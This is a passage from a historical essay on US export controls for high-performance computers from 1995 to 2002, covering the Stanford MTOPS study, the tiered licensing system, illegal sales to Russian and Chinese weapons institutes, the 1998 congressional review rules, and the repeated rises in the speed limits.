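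Computers built in Russia, China and India did not affect the result. India introduced its Param 8600 in 1992, after the United States supplied a Cray to the Indian weather bureau under safeguards that barred other scientists from using it. China had the Galaxy-II, which ran at 400 Mflops. Both countries had once stayed ahead of Western workstations by joining many slow processors, but the workstation companies had since adopted the same technique with faster chips, and their multiprocessors had become about a hundred times more powerful in three years. American products therefore set the uncontrollable level, which mattered a good deal in the later dispute.

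Clusters, or groups of linked workstations, were the hardest case. Goodman and colleagues had little doubt that they were uncontrollable, since every part of them was. They still left clusters out of L because the networks joining the workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a single machine. In one trial they cite, sixteen IBM workstations ran a weather model four times more slowly than one processor of an older Cray, and adding workstations beyond eight helped little. Clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying every possible key to a code. For such work, the uncontrollable level was already higher than the study's figure of 4,200.

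### What the F-22 needed

To find U, the authors had to learn the minimum computing power that made each military task worth doing. Few people had asked this before, and the Defense Department's data on about 700 uses mostly covered the computers people had and the ones they wanted. Engineers normally think their current machine is barely adequate, so the authors visited some and asked how little computing power they could manage with.

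The minimum computing power needed was often surprisingly low. Lockheed's engineers designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS, and the company's senior computing specialists thought that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. The F-22 was harder to design because it had to evade more kinds of radar and fly as a fighter. Its designers used a Cray of 958 MTOPS, the machine in the anecdote that McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat. According to Goodman and colleagues, the designers could probably have used the old IBM again, but the Cray was more economical because a slow computer leaves expensive engineers idle.

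The minimum computing power needed for a fixed problem usually falls over time as programmers find better methods, while the uncontrollable level rises to meet it. This had already happened for the F-22's design calculations. In 1995 the best uncontrollable machines were more than four times as fast as the Cray its designers had used. Refusing to sell someone a supercomputer could no longer keep them from doing those calculations. They still might not be able to build the aircraft, because according to the study, advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle to making stealth aircraft.

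The minimum also depends on how soon the result is needed. A computer that takes a month to find an encryption key is useless to someone who must read the message today, and a missile defence system must finish its calculations while the missile is still in the air. Simulating the sound that travels through a submarine's hull took ten to twenty hours per run on a Cray of 21,125 MTOPS, and the designers needed at least 2,000 runs. That is two to five years of continuous work on one machine, so a foreign navy with much slower computers had little chance of repeating it.

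The table gives some of the minimums that the study reports.

| Military use | Least performance needed (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A | 0.8 |
| Designing a stealth bomber (a rival to the B-2) | 189 |
| Forecasting global weather at 120 km resolution | about 200 |
| Designing a new strike aircraft | about 3,500 |
| Tracking anti-ship missiles by infrared from a ship | about 7,400 |
| Modelling sound in shallow water | 8,000 to 9,600 |
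| Forecasting battlefield weather at 45 km resolution | over 10,000 |
| Modelling the noise of water flowing past a submarine | about 21,000 |

Among the uses examined, one group needed at least roughly 7,000 MTOPS and another at least about 10,000. More than two thirds of the weapons research could run on machines whose export could not be controlled, but nearly every use in direct support of military operations needed at least 7,000 MTOPS. The operational systems had to work in real time, often inside an aircraft or a ship, where a room full of linked workstations would not fit.

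The two traditional reasons for controlling computers, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, were the weakest. Basic nuclear weapons had never needed a supercomputer, and improved designs required only 1,500 MTOPS, already far below the level at which controls could work. Codebreakers could use clusters instead of supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues concluded that neither reason justified a limit any longer, although they thought controls might still slow existing nuclear powers in refining their weapons or checking their stockpiles without tests.

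### Choosing a number and how long it would last

In mid-1995, a limit could be set anywhere between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study describes three ways of choosing a limit within such a range.

A cautious government could set the limit at the lower bound and control every computer it could, whether or not anyone knew of a military use for it. In 1995 the lower bound was 4,200 to 5,000 Mtops. Such a limit would be barely workable for a few months, and exporters would dispute it constantly.

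Alternatively, officials could set the limit just below the computing power needed for the least demanding military use they could still protect, which pointed to 7,000 MTOPS. Very few military uses needed between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a limit of 7,000 would protect almost as many as a limit of 4,000.

The remaining approach was to weigh sales against security. If many customers wanted machines slightly faster than the limit and few military uses needed them, raising it might be worth the loss in security. The best limit would be just above the speeds where many sales fell and just below those that many military uses needed, if such a point existed. The study did not attempt this balance for 1995. It did note that companies had sold only a few dozen machines of around 7,000 MTOPS worldwide, at several million dollars each, so exporters would gain little at first. It expected the price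 to fall below a million dollars within one to three years.

They advised against a higher limit for now. A limit between 7,000 and 10,000 would release computers for missile tracking and submarine detection, and one between 10,000 and 15,000 would release computers for military weather forecasting and unmanned aircraft.

Combining the forecast for L with the groups of military uses shows how long a limit of 7,000 could last.

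| Year | Uncontrollable level (MTOPS) | Next military uses above it | Could a limit of 7,000 work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | from about 7,000 | Yes |
| 1996 | 4,800 | from about 7,000 | Yes |
| 1997 | 7,600 | from about 8,000 | No |
| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | from about 20,000 | No |

A government that adopted 7,000 at the start of 1996 could expect the limit to last about a year, and perhaps less. Many workstation models make most of their lifetime sales in the first two years, and the study acknowledged that some might become uncontrollable after one. It still projected that 7,000 would hold until early 1997. But if models become uncontrollable after one year, the machines behind the 7,600 figure do so in 1996, and on the study's own numbers the limit fails some time that year.

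For this reason they recommended a new calculation at least every twelve months. Updating L would take little work, since most of the facts were in sales brochures and trade magazines. Governments had previously put off reviews until industry pressure became too great to ignore, as in 1993.

### How the premises could fail

A yearly review can change the limit, but a new limit will not make the policy work if its premises are no longer true. Goodman and colleagues described how each premise might fail.

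The first would no longer hold if the uncontrollable level rose past what every important military use required and no demanding new uses appeared. Budgets might cause this as much as technology, because armed forces short of money buy cheap commercial machines and do the best they can with them. An adversary can then achieve the same results on the same machines. The Pentagon's computing was already moving in this direction.

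The second would fail if the countries able to use fast computers were no longer adversaries. The study leaves this question outside its scope.

The third would fail if the fastest uncontrollable machines caught up with the fastest machines in existence, leaving no room to draw a line. This could happen if manufacturers stopped building special machines and instead combined ordinary parts that anyone could buy. In June 1995 the gap between the two was still wide. About 250 of the world's 500 most powerful computers were above the uncontrollable level, and that proportion was expected to hold for at least two years.

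The speed measure was another weak point. During the Gulf War, most of the American military's communications network ran on Sun workstations rated at 20.8 and 53.3 MTOPS. The network could not cope in late 1990, but it worked efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991, and engineers had changed only the software. No limit on speed could have kept such a network from an adversary, and the authors warned the government not to delude itself that the policy was slowing such work.

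Their long-term proposal was for officials to keep a list of military tasks worth denying to others, and to remove each one when ordinary computers could do it at a similar cost. A licence would then depend on whether a machine matched the profile of a task still on the list, including its memory, internal connections, size and reliability as well as its speed. This would have moved the policy some way back towards control by purpose, but the licensing office would have lost much of the simplicity that had made MTOPS attractive.

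### The four tiers of January 1996

Clinton announced the new policy on 6 October 1995, a month before Stanford published the study, and the regulations followed in January 1996. Stanford's researchers had already briefed officials on their findings, so the study's numbers are easy to recognise in the rules. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), which examines the decision, gives the policy's terms.

| Tier | Number of countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
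|---|---|---|
| 1, such as Japan and Western Europe | 28 | Never, though exporters kept records |
| 2, such as South Korea and Brazil | 106 | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3, such as China, Russia, India and Israel | 50 | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or weapons work; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| 4, such as Iran and North Korea | 7 | For practically any computer, with refusal expected |

Officials sorted the countries by six criteria: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, quality of export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions, and past record with licences. Tiering was a rough substitute for the second premise, because it ranked governments by how much Washington distrusted them rather than by what they could do with a faster computer.

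The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 matched the study's advice to stop just short of the first group of military uses, and the 10,000 limit for Tier 2 coincided with the start of the second group. The 2,000 limit for military buyers had no such basis. It was less than half the uncontrollable level, and the study had argued that limits set so low were futile. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it or produce any document that did. It was the same limit that the industry had sought in 1993 and Japan had not accepted.

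Because the same country had two limits, the rule also required exporters to determine whether each buyer was civilian or military, check their customers and keep records. In China, the distinction could be hard to draw without information that only the US government had. Congress returned part of the job to the government in a law that took effect in 1998.

The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, while recorded exports of such machines rose from 301 to 3,330. These figures if anything understate the rise, because the later count excluded machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not account for all of the change. Close allies in Tier 1 bought most of the machines. Tier 3 countries bought 220 of the 3,967 exported between January 1996 and September 1997, including 77 bought by China,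 28 by Russia and 19 by India.

### Did anyone assess the danger?

Arquilla (1996), an early critic who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, accepted most of the policy. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* considered strategies ranging from a complete ban to free sale and judged a mixture best. But Arquilla objected that the Stanford study had worked out limits carefully without addressing the risks of selling to political and military rivals. He thought the policy rested on a kind of technological determinism, in which whatever nobody could stop was fit to be sold.

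He worried more about the balance of conventional forces than about nuclear weapons. He expected information-age warfare, which needed between 1,000 and 8,000 MTOPS for sensors and image analysis. By his account, the best machines in Russia and China reached about 1,500 MTOPS, so the new rules let civilian buyers there acquire computers more than four times as fast without a licence.

Arquilla also asked why the United States should make a rival's path easier, even at computing speeds it could not fully control. Britain had asked the same question about France in the mid-nineteenth century, and its controls on steam engines raised French costs by more than 35 per cent. France responded by building its own steam engine industry. India, long refused American supercomputers, had likewise developed machines of about 3,000 MTOPS. These cases suggest that a ban delays a rival but also leads it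 to become a competitor.

Goodman and colleagues agreed with Arquilla that delay and extra expense are worth imposing on an adversary, but disagreed about how much of either a limit below L could impose. They expected a buyer who evaded the rules to pay only a small premium, because a multiprocessor could run for years without help from its maker. Neither side estimated the size of that premium.

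The wider debate began after unlicensed American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Senate subcommittee chairman asked how the 1996 decision was made. In September 1998, GAO reported two serious gaps in the study central to that decision. The sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study discussed only American uses. It also offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. It did not estimate the cost of tracking them, and its thresholds were vague, such as 200 to several thousand units.

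The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The study gives prices, sales channels and upgrade methods, which show how a machine could escape the controls. It does not show that any had, and it records that Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident they knew where nearly all their machines were. When GAO asked government agencies for cases of foreign buyers upgrading American machines in breach of the rules, they had none. Buyers may not have been doing this, but it is equally possible that nobody was looking, since inspections at the time checked only that a computer was present, not what it was doing.

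GAO and the Stanford study disagreed about what a limit should be measured against. American law referred to foreign availability, meaning that buyers could get comparable goods in sufficient quantity from outside the United States without restriction. GAO applied this standard and found little foreign competition, because American subsidiaries mostly competed with one another and the few Japanese and German makers worked under controls similar to American ones. It concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The Stanford study had instead examined whether American machines would leak past the controls. By that standard, the level of computing power available was at least twice as high, and American sales had created it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also told GAO that the United States helped to create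 foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. It defended the decision by citing rapid technical change, wide availability, the difficulty of control, and the limited need for fast computers in military work. William Reinsch, who was in charge of export controls, had told reporters in 1995 that this was "not a happy reality, but it is the technological reality". GAO answered that the department's own report to Congress in March 1998 had called for limits above the level of foreign availability. It also noted that the Defense Department, in its official list of critical technologies, treated high-performance computing as essential to modern warfare.

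Some people suspected that the government made the change simply to benefit the computer industry. The government expected it to add nearly ten per cent a year to computer exports, and Clinton called it good for American workers and business. Arquilla looked for evidence that campaign donations had bought the policy and found little. Computer companies gave about $720,000 to congressional candidates in the 1994 elections, against $15.5 million from agriculture. But he noted that Silicon Valley was in a state with many electoral votes and that 1996 was an election year. The industry's success in 1993 also suggests that access to the president mattered more than donations.

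The Defense Department said it had considered the risks and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO asked to see the others, reviewed the four that officials identified, and found that the Stanford study was the only one officials cited repeatedly in briefings and testimony. A former Defense official said the department had not assessed the threat because nobody had told it to.

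The 1995 study acknowledged its limits. The researchers had about three months, from late April to late July, and could interview only a small fraction of the people whose work they classified. Their minimum computing requirements were partly subjective and based on American practice. Scientists in countries with poor hardware sometimes find better methods, which would lower the true requirements and shrink the set of uses that a limit could protect. The study had asked the US government to collect data systematically on how other countries used these machines, but Goodman told GAO that the government was not doing so. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up from CISAC, the same Stanford centre, re-examined whether the premises still held. It also supported a change, welcomed by GAO, under which officials would judge each computer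 by the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it. That would bring some of the "uncontrollable" machines back under the rules.

In June 1998, at the request of a House committee, the Department of Energy finally completed a country-by-country assessment for nuclear weapons. China stood to gain most from faster computers, especially under a ban on all nuclear tests. Russia would gain less because it had already done so much testing. India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons that May, could now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Such a finding could have supplied the missing reason for a 2,000 MTOPS limit on military buyers, but according to the Stanford study, computers of that speed had been uncontrollable since at least 1995.

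## 1997 to 2000: machines in weapons laboratories and new rules from Congress

In January 1997 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, boasted to reporters that his nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained fast American computers. Three months earlier the US government had declined to license such a sale. Physics Today later wrote that Washington might never have learned of the shipments without the boast. By that summer American officials had also traced a computer to a military institute in Changsha, China. Congress responded by taking back some of the discretion that the 1996 rules had given to exporters.

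### The IBM computers at Sarov

The Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb at Arzamas-16, a laboratory in the closed town of Sarov. *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), a bulletin from the US government's information service (USIS), gives the Justice Department's account of how the laboratory got its IBM computers.

IBM's Russian subsidiary began negotiating with the laboratory early in 1995 through a Russian firm, Jet InfoSystems. In February 1996 IBM applied to the Commerce Department for a licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. IBM planned to ship from Germany, so it also needed permission from the German government, which refused in May.

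At about the same time the subsidiary opened a separate negotiation with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet, over a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. It arranged for laboratory staff to inspect a similar network at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort sixteen computers, two switches and some software for about $1.5 million, knowing they would go to Sarov, and nobody applied for a licence. A freight forwarder in the Netherlands received the goods and sent them on by truck.

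In mid-October the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not approve the original application. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*, the Defense and Energy Departments had voted against it, Commerce had taken no position, and the State Department had not replied when asked. In November an IBM employee helped install the sixteen machines, and Ofort ordered a seventeenth for about $600,000. The seventeenth left the Netherlands in February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's boast. Miller (1998) reports in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that the Moscow office had told IBM's headquarters the machines were for oil field research.

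The subsidiary broke a rule that required a licence for a computer of any speed if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it in work on nuclear explosives. The speed limits alone might have allowed the main sale. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* gives the IBM machines an estimated capability of 10,000 MTOPS. Under the CTP formula, sixteen equal machines with that combined rating would score about 800 each, well below the 2,000 limit for military buyers in Tier 3.

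In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to seventeen counts and paid $8.67 million in criminal and civil penalties, the legal maximum and about four times the value of the sales. Jet later paid $40,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998), Russia refused to return sixteen of the computers and said it did not know where the seventeenth was. Russian officials maintained that American negotiators had promised them supercomputers in return for signing the nuclear test ban, which the Clinton administration denied. After two years of talks, the Russians moved the sixteen machines from the weapons laboratory to a new civilian computing centre, also in Sarov, which opened in October 1999.

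### The Sun computer at Changsha

The Chinese case involved one server, a Sun E5000 rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. Its rating fell between the two Tier 3 limits, so selling it to a buyer in China required a licence only if the buyer was military.

*High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the 1999 report by the House committee that investigated technology sales to China, describes the sale of a Sun server. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer, Automated Systems, sold the server to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Someone resold it before delivery to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which received it in March 1997. In its charging letter, the Bureau of Export Administration (2002) alleged that Sun's Hong Kong subsidiary had caused a false statement to reach investigators on 31 March, naming the buyer as "China Scientific Inst." and the purpose as "city electricity".

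Frank Deliberti, an enforcement official at the Commerce Department, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the Changsha institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to recover its computer. The dealer told Sun it had believed the customer was an educational institute. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any link to the military. It then said that the institute did not exist and the paperwork was fictitious. It said the real buyer was a company called Yuanwang, reportedly an arm of the defence science commission. The American settlement documents give the institute's street address and its other name, the National University of Defense Technology.

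The server was back in the United States by early November 1997. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said the episode showed that the system worked. *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?*, a 1997 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, replied that officials had discovered the diversion only because congressional committees had asked them to look. The department said it had stepped up its scrutiny of sales after reports of improper purchases in Tier 3 countries, so the safeguards that caught the Sun machine were partly a response to earlier failures. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Sun settled 24 export charges, some about other sales, for $291,000 in December 2003, almost seven years after the shipment, and the dealer paid $22,000.

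### What a seller had to know

Before 1996 an American company needed an individual licence to sell a high-performance computer almost anywhere except Japan, so investigators could identify a violation by finding a shipment without one. The 1996 rules dropped this requirement for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS sold to civilian buyers in Tier 3, and left the exporter to decide whether a buyer was civilian and keep a record. To prove a violation, the Commerce Department now had to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that the customer was military or was working on weapons. The records were of limited help, because some companies listed dealers as the final users.

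A second Russian sale shows how little some exporters checked their customers. Mikhailov's other new computers were Silicon Graphics servers at Chelyabinsk-70, the country's other main weapons laboratory. The company said its Russian customer had described the work as environmental science. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) notes that the Commerce Department's own 1995 directory of Russian defence firms listed the customer as a nuclear weapons design centre, and that the customer's website said much the same. The company's chief executive admitted it had been naïve. The company eventually pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay nearly $1.2 million in fines and penalties. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project and campaigned for tighter controls, called the 1996 arrangement a "dishonor system" in which exporters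 made money by not looking into their customers.

The three sales went wrong in different ways. IBM's subsidiary knew who its customer was, Silicon Graphics failed to check who its customer was, and the papers for the Sun server listed the wrong buyer. A government review before shipment would probably have stopped the Silicon Graphics sale, but it would have been less useful against a false name and useless against a seller that did not disclose what it knew.

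### The computer provisions of the 1998 defence act

Congress nevertheless chose to require review before shipment. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, attached the provisions to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. The president's national security adviser threatened a veto, but the White House backed down and Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the act as partly a response to the Cox Committee's report, but that cannot be right because the House did not create that committee until 1998.

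The amended text survives in the notes to the U.S. Code's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Section 1211 set up a procedure for every proposed export of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country:

1. The exporter notifies the Commerce Department.
2. Commerce passes the notice within 24 hours to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. Each of the five agencies has ten days from the original notice to object in writing.
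4. If no agency objects, the exporter may ship. If any one of them does, the exporter must apply for a licence, even if the sale would otherwise qualify for an exception.

An objection did not prohibit the sale. It moved the decision about the buyer from the company to the government.

The same section limited the president's freedom to raise the 2,000 figure. The president first had to send four congressional committees a report on how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, every militarily significant use of machines at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days. That was long for this industry, because if chips double in speed every eighteen months, as Commerce officials often said, they become about a quarter faster in six. In October 2000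 Congress cut the wait to 60 days for any new level submitted from then on.

Removing a country from Tier 3 took 120 days' notice, which did not change when the wait for a new speed level was shortened in 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that wait was cut from 120 days to 60, but they also give its original length as six months. The six-month figure matches the 180 days in Johnston and in a hearing of May 2000, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). The act barred the president from removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO (Russia and China) or countries that had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and whose ratification the test ban needed (India, Pakistan and Israel).

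Section 1212 required a list of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported since the rules changed in January 1996, and the buyer of each. Section 1213 required the Commerce Department to inspect each such computer after it reached a Tier 3 country, report to Congress every year and explain any inspections it missed. Section 1214 ordered a GAO study of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS and let exporters ask the government about doubtful customers. Section 1215 named the committees that would receive the reports.

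### Notices in practice

The notices rarely led to a licence. GAO counted 4,092 computers that the government approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China. Only 141, or 3.4 per cent, needed a licence. GAO treated the need for a licence as a sign that the buyer might have military or weapons connections, so the procedure brought some questionable sales to officials' attention. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 1999, the committee chairman cited GAO's conclusion that the procedure had helped to keep American supercomputers from dangerous users.

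A Defense Department study of November 1998, which *High Performance Computers* summarises, gave a less confident assessment. Reviewers assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A foreign buyer could also appoint an agent in the United States to file the notice, and an agent who knew nothing of the real use could truthfully report nothing about it. The study also described how a customer could get round the limits by notifying the government of a computer just under 7,000 MTOPS and later adding processors rated below 2,000 each, which needed no notice.

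### Inspections in practice

Inspections after delivery had a poor record before Congress made them compulsory. In 1997 the Commerce Department asked for 22 inspections in Tier 3 countries and completed 17, all with favourable results. In January 1998 the Republican majority of a Senate subcommittee complained that nobody had checked any supercomputer in China before or after export. If that was right, none of the 17 inspections took place there. China had refused such visits since the early 1980s on grounds of sovereignty.

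In June 1998 China agreed to allow some inspections of computers imported from the United States, but the House committee judged that the conditions made the agreement useless. By the committee's account, American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any inspection, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. China would decide when to inspect and would allow no inspection more than six months after a computer arrived. Iain Baird, a Commerce Department official, described the terms more mildly, saying that the ministry inspected in the presence of the American commercial attaché. The agreement did not cover earlier shipments, and the department said that most later sales also fell outside its terms. By mid-November 1998 the department had completed one inspection in China and had one pending.

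GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports the worldwide result for the first year. The department had completed inspections of 104, or 27 per cent, of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998 that needed one. All 104 were favourable, meaning that someone had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. These results are limited evidence of compliance, because a government with something to hide could keep a machine out of the completed cases by refusing or delaying the visit. One inspection still in progress had already revealed the possible diversion of two computers to a military user.

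Even a completed visit established little more than where a machine was. The officials who made the visits had no special computer training, and weapons laboratory experts said it was easy to hide what a computer was really doing. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed computer logs, made no visits at short notice and did no remote monitoring. They considered exporters responsible for compliance with any safeguards. In the 1970s, Western specialists had visited the largest Soviet installations every month, but those were only a handful of machines.

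There were more inspections than the staff could handle. In October 1999 Congress limited inspections to computers above whatever level currently triggered a notice, so that each increase in the level would also release older machines from inspection. It also told the president to seek a more open arrangement with China. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified that about 700 inspections were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer advanced enough to control. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Garcia also said Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines with potential military uses.

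### The Cox Committee on computers

The House had set up its Select Committee, under Representative Christopher Cox, to find out whether American satellite companies had passed technology to China. Its mandate also covered other transfers, including computers. The committee completed a classified report on 3 January 1999 and released a public version on 25 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

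The committee's most serious judgment on computers was that China had been using them for nuclear weapons work. The public chapter offers little direct evidence for this, and the committee acknowledged that information about how China used such machines was limited. The evidence may be in the classified version. The technical argument is clearer. The Energy Department believed that China had the most to gain from faster computers under a test ban. A complete three-dimensional simulation of a warhead needed a million MTOPS or more, about a hundred times the power of the best American machines sold to China. Computers between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were useful for simpler two-dimensional models, though the committee called their precise value unclear. It feared that they would help China exploit stolen American warhead designs without new tests.

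The committee also reported that sales were rising fast. It counted 23 unlicensed exports to China between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, 123 in 1997 and 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Including 23 licensed machines, China might have received 603 in all. However, the 1998 figure counts notices of intended sales. GAO counted 390 actual exports to all the Tier 3 countries in a fiscal year that ended in the same month, so many of the 434 cannot have shipped by then. About 77 per cent of the machines rated below 4,000 MTOPS, a level that the Stanford study had already classed as uncontrollable in 1995.

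The committee also found that foreign researchers were using computers at American weapons laboratories, some of them over the internet. Under the export rules this could count as an export, even though the machines never left the United States. Controls on shipping hardware could not stop someone who only needed an account. Foreign nationals used one laboratory computer well above the control threshold without any licence. The laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and many had trouble converting from the units they did use.

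The committee supported selling computers to China for commercial but not military purposes. It recommended that Congress require tests of how well computers bound for export, including computers linked together, could do military work, and that intelligence agencies assess the threat from sales to China every year. It also recommended that the government press China for open inspections and, if China refused, lower the speed limits on computers sold there and deny some licences. It wanted the government to encourage other manufacturing countries to adopt similar policies.

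The White House (1999) called most of the committee's recommendations across all subjects constructive and said it was already carrying them out. On computers, it agreed that sales should serve commercial purposes and that American officials should be able to visit licensed machines. It did not accept that unannounced visits were achievable, in China or anywhere else, and thought inspecting every site regardless of the customer's business would waste effort. In July 1999, two months after the report's release, Clinton announced higher limits for Tier 3.

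### Could anyone have tracked these machines?

The administration had made its main argument before the act passed, in the Bureau of Export Administration's 1997 testimony to Congress. The bureau said that "we cannot control the uncontrollable". It argued that nobody could stop the spread of computers below 4,000 MTOPS, and that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. Single chips already ran at 1,300 MTOPS, and the bureau expected the 2,000 MTOPS threshold to cover video games within a year or two. It also argued that enforcing such a threshold would take inspectors away from more dangerous goods.

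The Russian cases count against part of this argument. According to the Arms Control Association, Russian officials said the IBM system was ten times as powerful as any they had used before. Arzamas-16 was one of Russia's most important laboratories, and it would presumably have owned such machines already if they had been freely available. Instead, it spent over a year negotiating and, after Germany had refused to let IBM ship it a first machine, bought through an intermediary, with the help of a complicit seller and a Dutch freight forwarder. The controls had evidently kept these machines out until 1996, even though the Stanford study had concluded in 1995 that machines of 4,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable.

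But the way the laboratory got its computers supports the bureau's position. It used standard machines, dealers and an ordinary truck, and no inspector noticed. The purchase became public because a minister wanted to show off. The committee also conceded in its technical afterword that any country with enough money could reach roughly 50,000 MTOPS by linking ordinary computers. Officials did trace and recover the Sun server about eight months after its delivery in Changsha, but the manufacturer cooperated and both governments wanted the matter closed. Officials could not give the same attention to each of the 1,924 computers approved for China in less than two years.

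Monitoring devices built into the computers might have reduced the need for visits. The committee's chapter describes several that engineers had been developing since 1994: an operating system that would run only approved programs, a sealed recorder like an aircraft's black box, and software that would stop the computer unless the manufacturer renewed it at fixed times. It also cites a 1996 RAND study of tags that could report an object's location by satellite. RAND warned that every seller would have to fit the tags, because buyers would otherwise choose untagged goods. Nobody had yet shown that the built-in safeguards were cheap, reliable and hard for a determined owner to defeat, and specialists doubted that manufacturers would adopt them soon.

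## 1999 to 2006: why the limit kept rising and MTOPS was dropped

The government could not inspect thousands of computers, but it could reduce the number that needed inspecting by raising the limit. President Clinton raised the limit in July 1999, for the first time since he created the four tiers, and three more times before he left office in January 2001. President Bush raised it again a year later.

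Accounts of some of the steps differ, so the table below follows the official notices. McLoughlin and Fergusson, for example, put the Tier 2 limit of early 2000 at 30,000 MTOPS, but the rule (Federal Register, 2000) set it at 33,000. They also date the last increase to 5 March 2002, but the official notice gives 3 March (Federal Register, 2002).

| Announced (in force) | Limit in MTOPS | Main reason |
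|---|---|---|
| June 1991 (1992) | 195, as the definition of a supercomputer | The United States and Japan wanted a figure in place of a list of named machines |
| December 1993 (February 1994) | 1,500, for the same definition | Workstations had passed 195 |
| October 1995 (January 1996) | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers | Officials expected machines of up to 7,000 to be widely available within two years |
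| July 1999 (August 1999; January 2000 for military buyers) | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Officials judged machines of up to 6,500 too common to control |
| February 2000 (March 2000; August 2000 for military buyers) | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Machines of up to 12,500 were widely available |
| August 2000 (October 2000) | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 for all buyers | Machines of up to 28,000 were widely available |
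| January 2001 (January 2001) | Tier 2: no limit. Tier 3: 85,000 | Fast computing was widely available, partly through clusters of personal computers |
| January 2002 (March 2002) | Tier 3: 190,000 | Computers of this speed were widely available |

The table leaves out Tiers 1 and 4, whose rules stayed essentially the same after 1996. In January 2001, the Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) abolished Tier 2 and moved its members, including Burma, Liberia and Somalia, into Tier 1 on the ground that they posed no security threat.

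The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gave a military reason for one of that year's figures, stating that computers at and above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic uses. Officials gave no such reason in the notices for any later figure. In August 1999 the civilian limit for Tier 3, the group that included China and Russia, still rose above 10,000 MTOPS.

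### The pace of the increases

The Tier 3 civilian limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of about 27. That is 4.76 doublings, since 2^4.76 is about 27. The first limit took effect on 22 January 1996 and the last on 3 March 2002, 73.4 months later, so:

73.4 ÷ 4.76 = 15.4 months per doubling

Measured from one announcement to the other, the limit for civilian buyers doubled every 15.7 months. The limit for military buyers rose from 2,000 to the same 190,000 MTOPS, so it doubled about every 11 months.

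The limit rose unevenly. Between January 1996 and August 1999 the civilian limit rose only once, by a factor of 1.8. Over the next 31 months it rose by a factor of 15, doubling about every eight months. Officials had meant the 1996 limits to last 18 to 24 months, but they lasted 42. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, the administration had been expected to act from the beginning of 1999 but waited to deflect partisan attacks. By then a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, and single chips were expected to exceed 2,000 MTOPS, the limit for Chinese and Russian military buyers, within months. Much of the rapid rise after 1999 was therefore the government catching up with faster chips.

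### How officials chose the numbers

From 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it used much the same method each time. Officials asked the industry which processors it would sell in large numbers over the coming months, worked out the rating of a common server built from them, and set the limit at or slightly above that figure.

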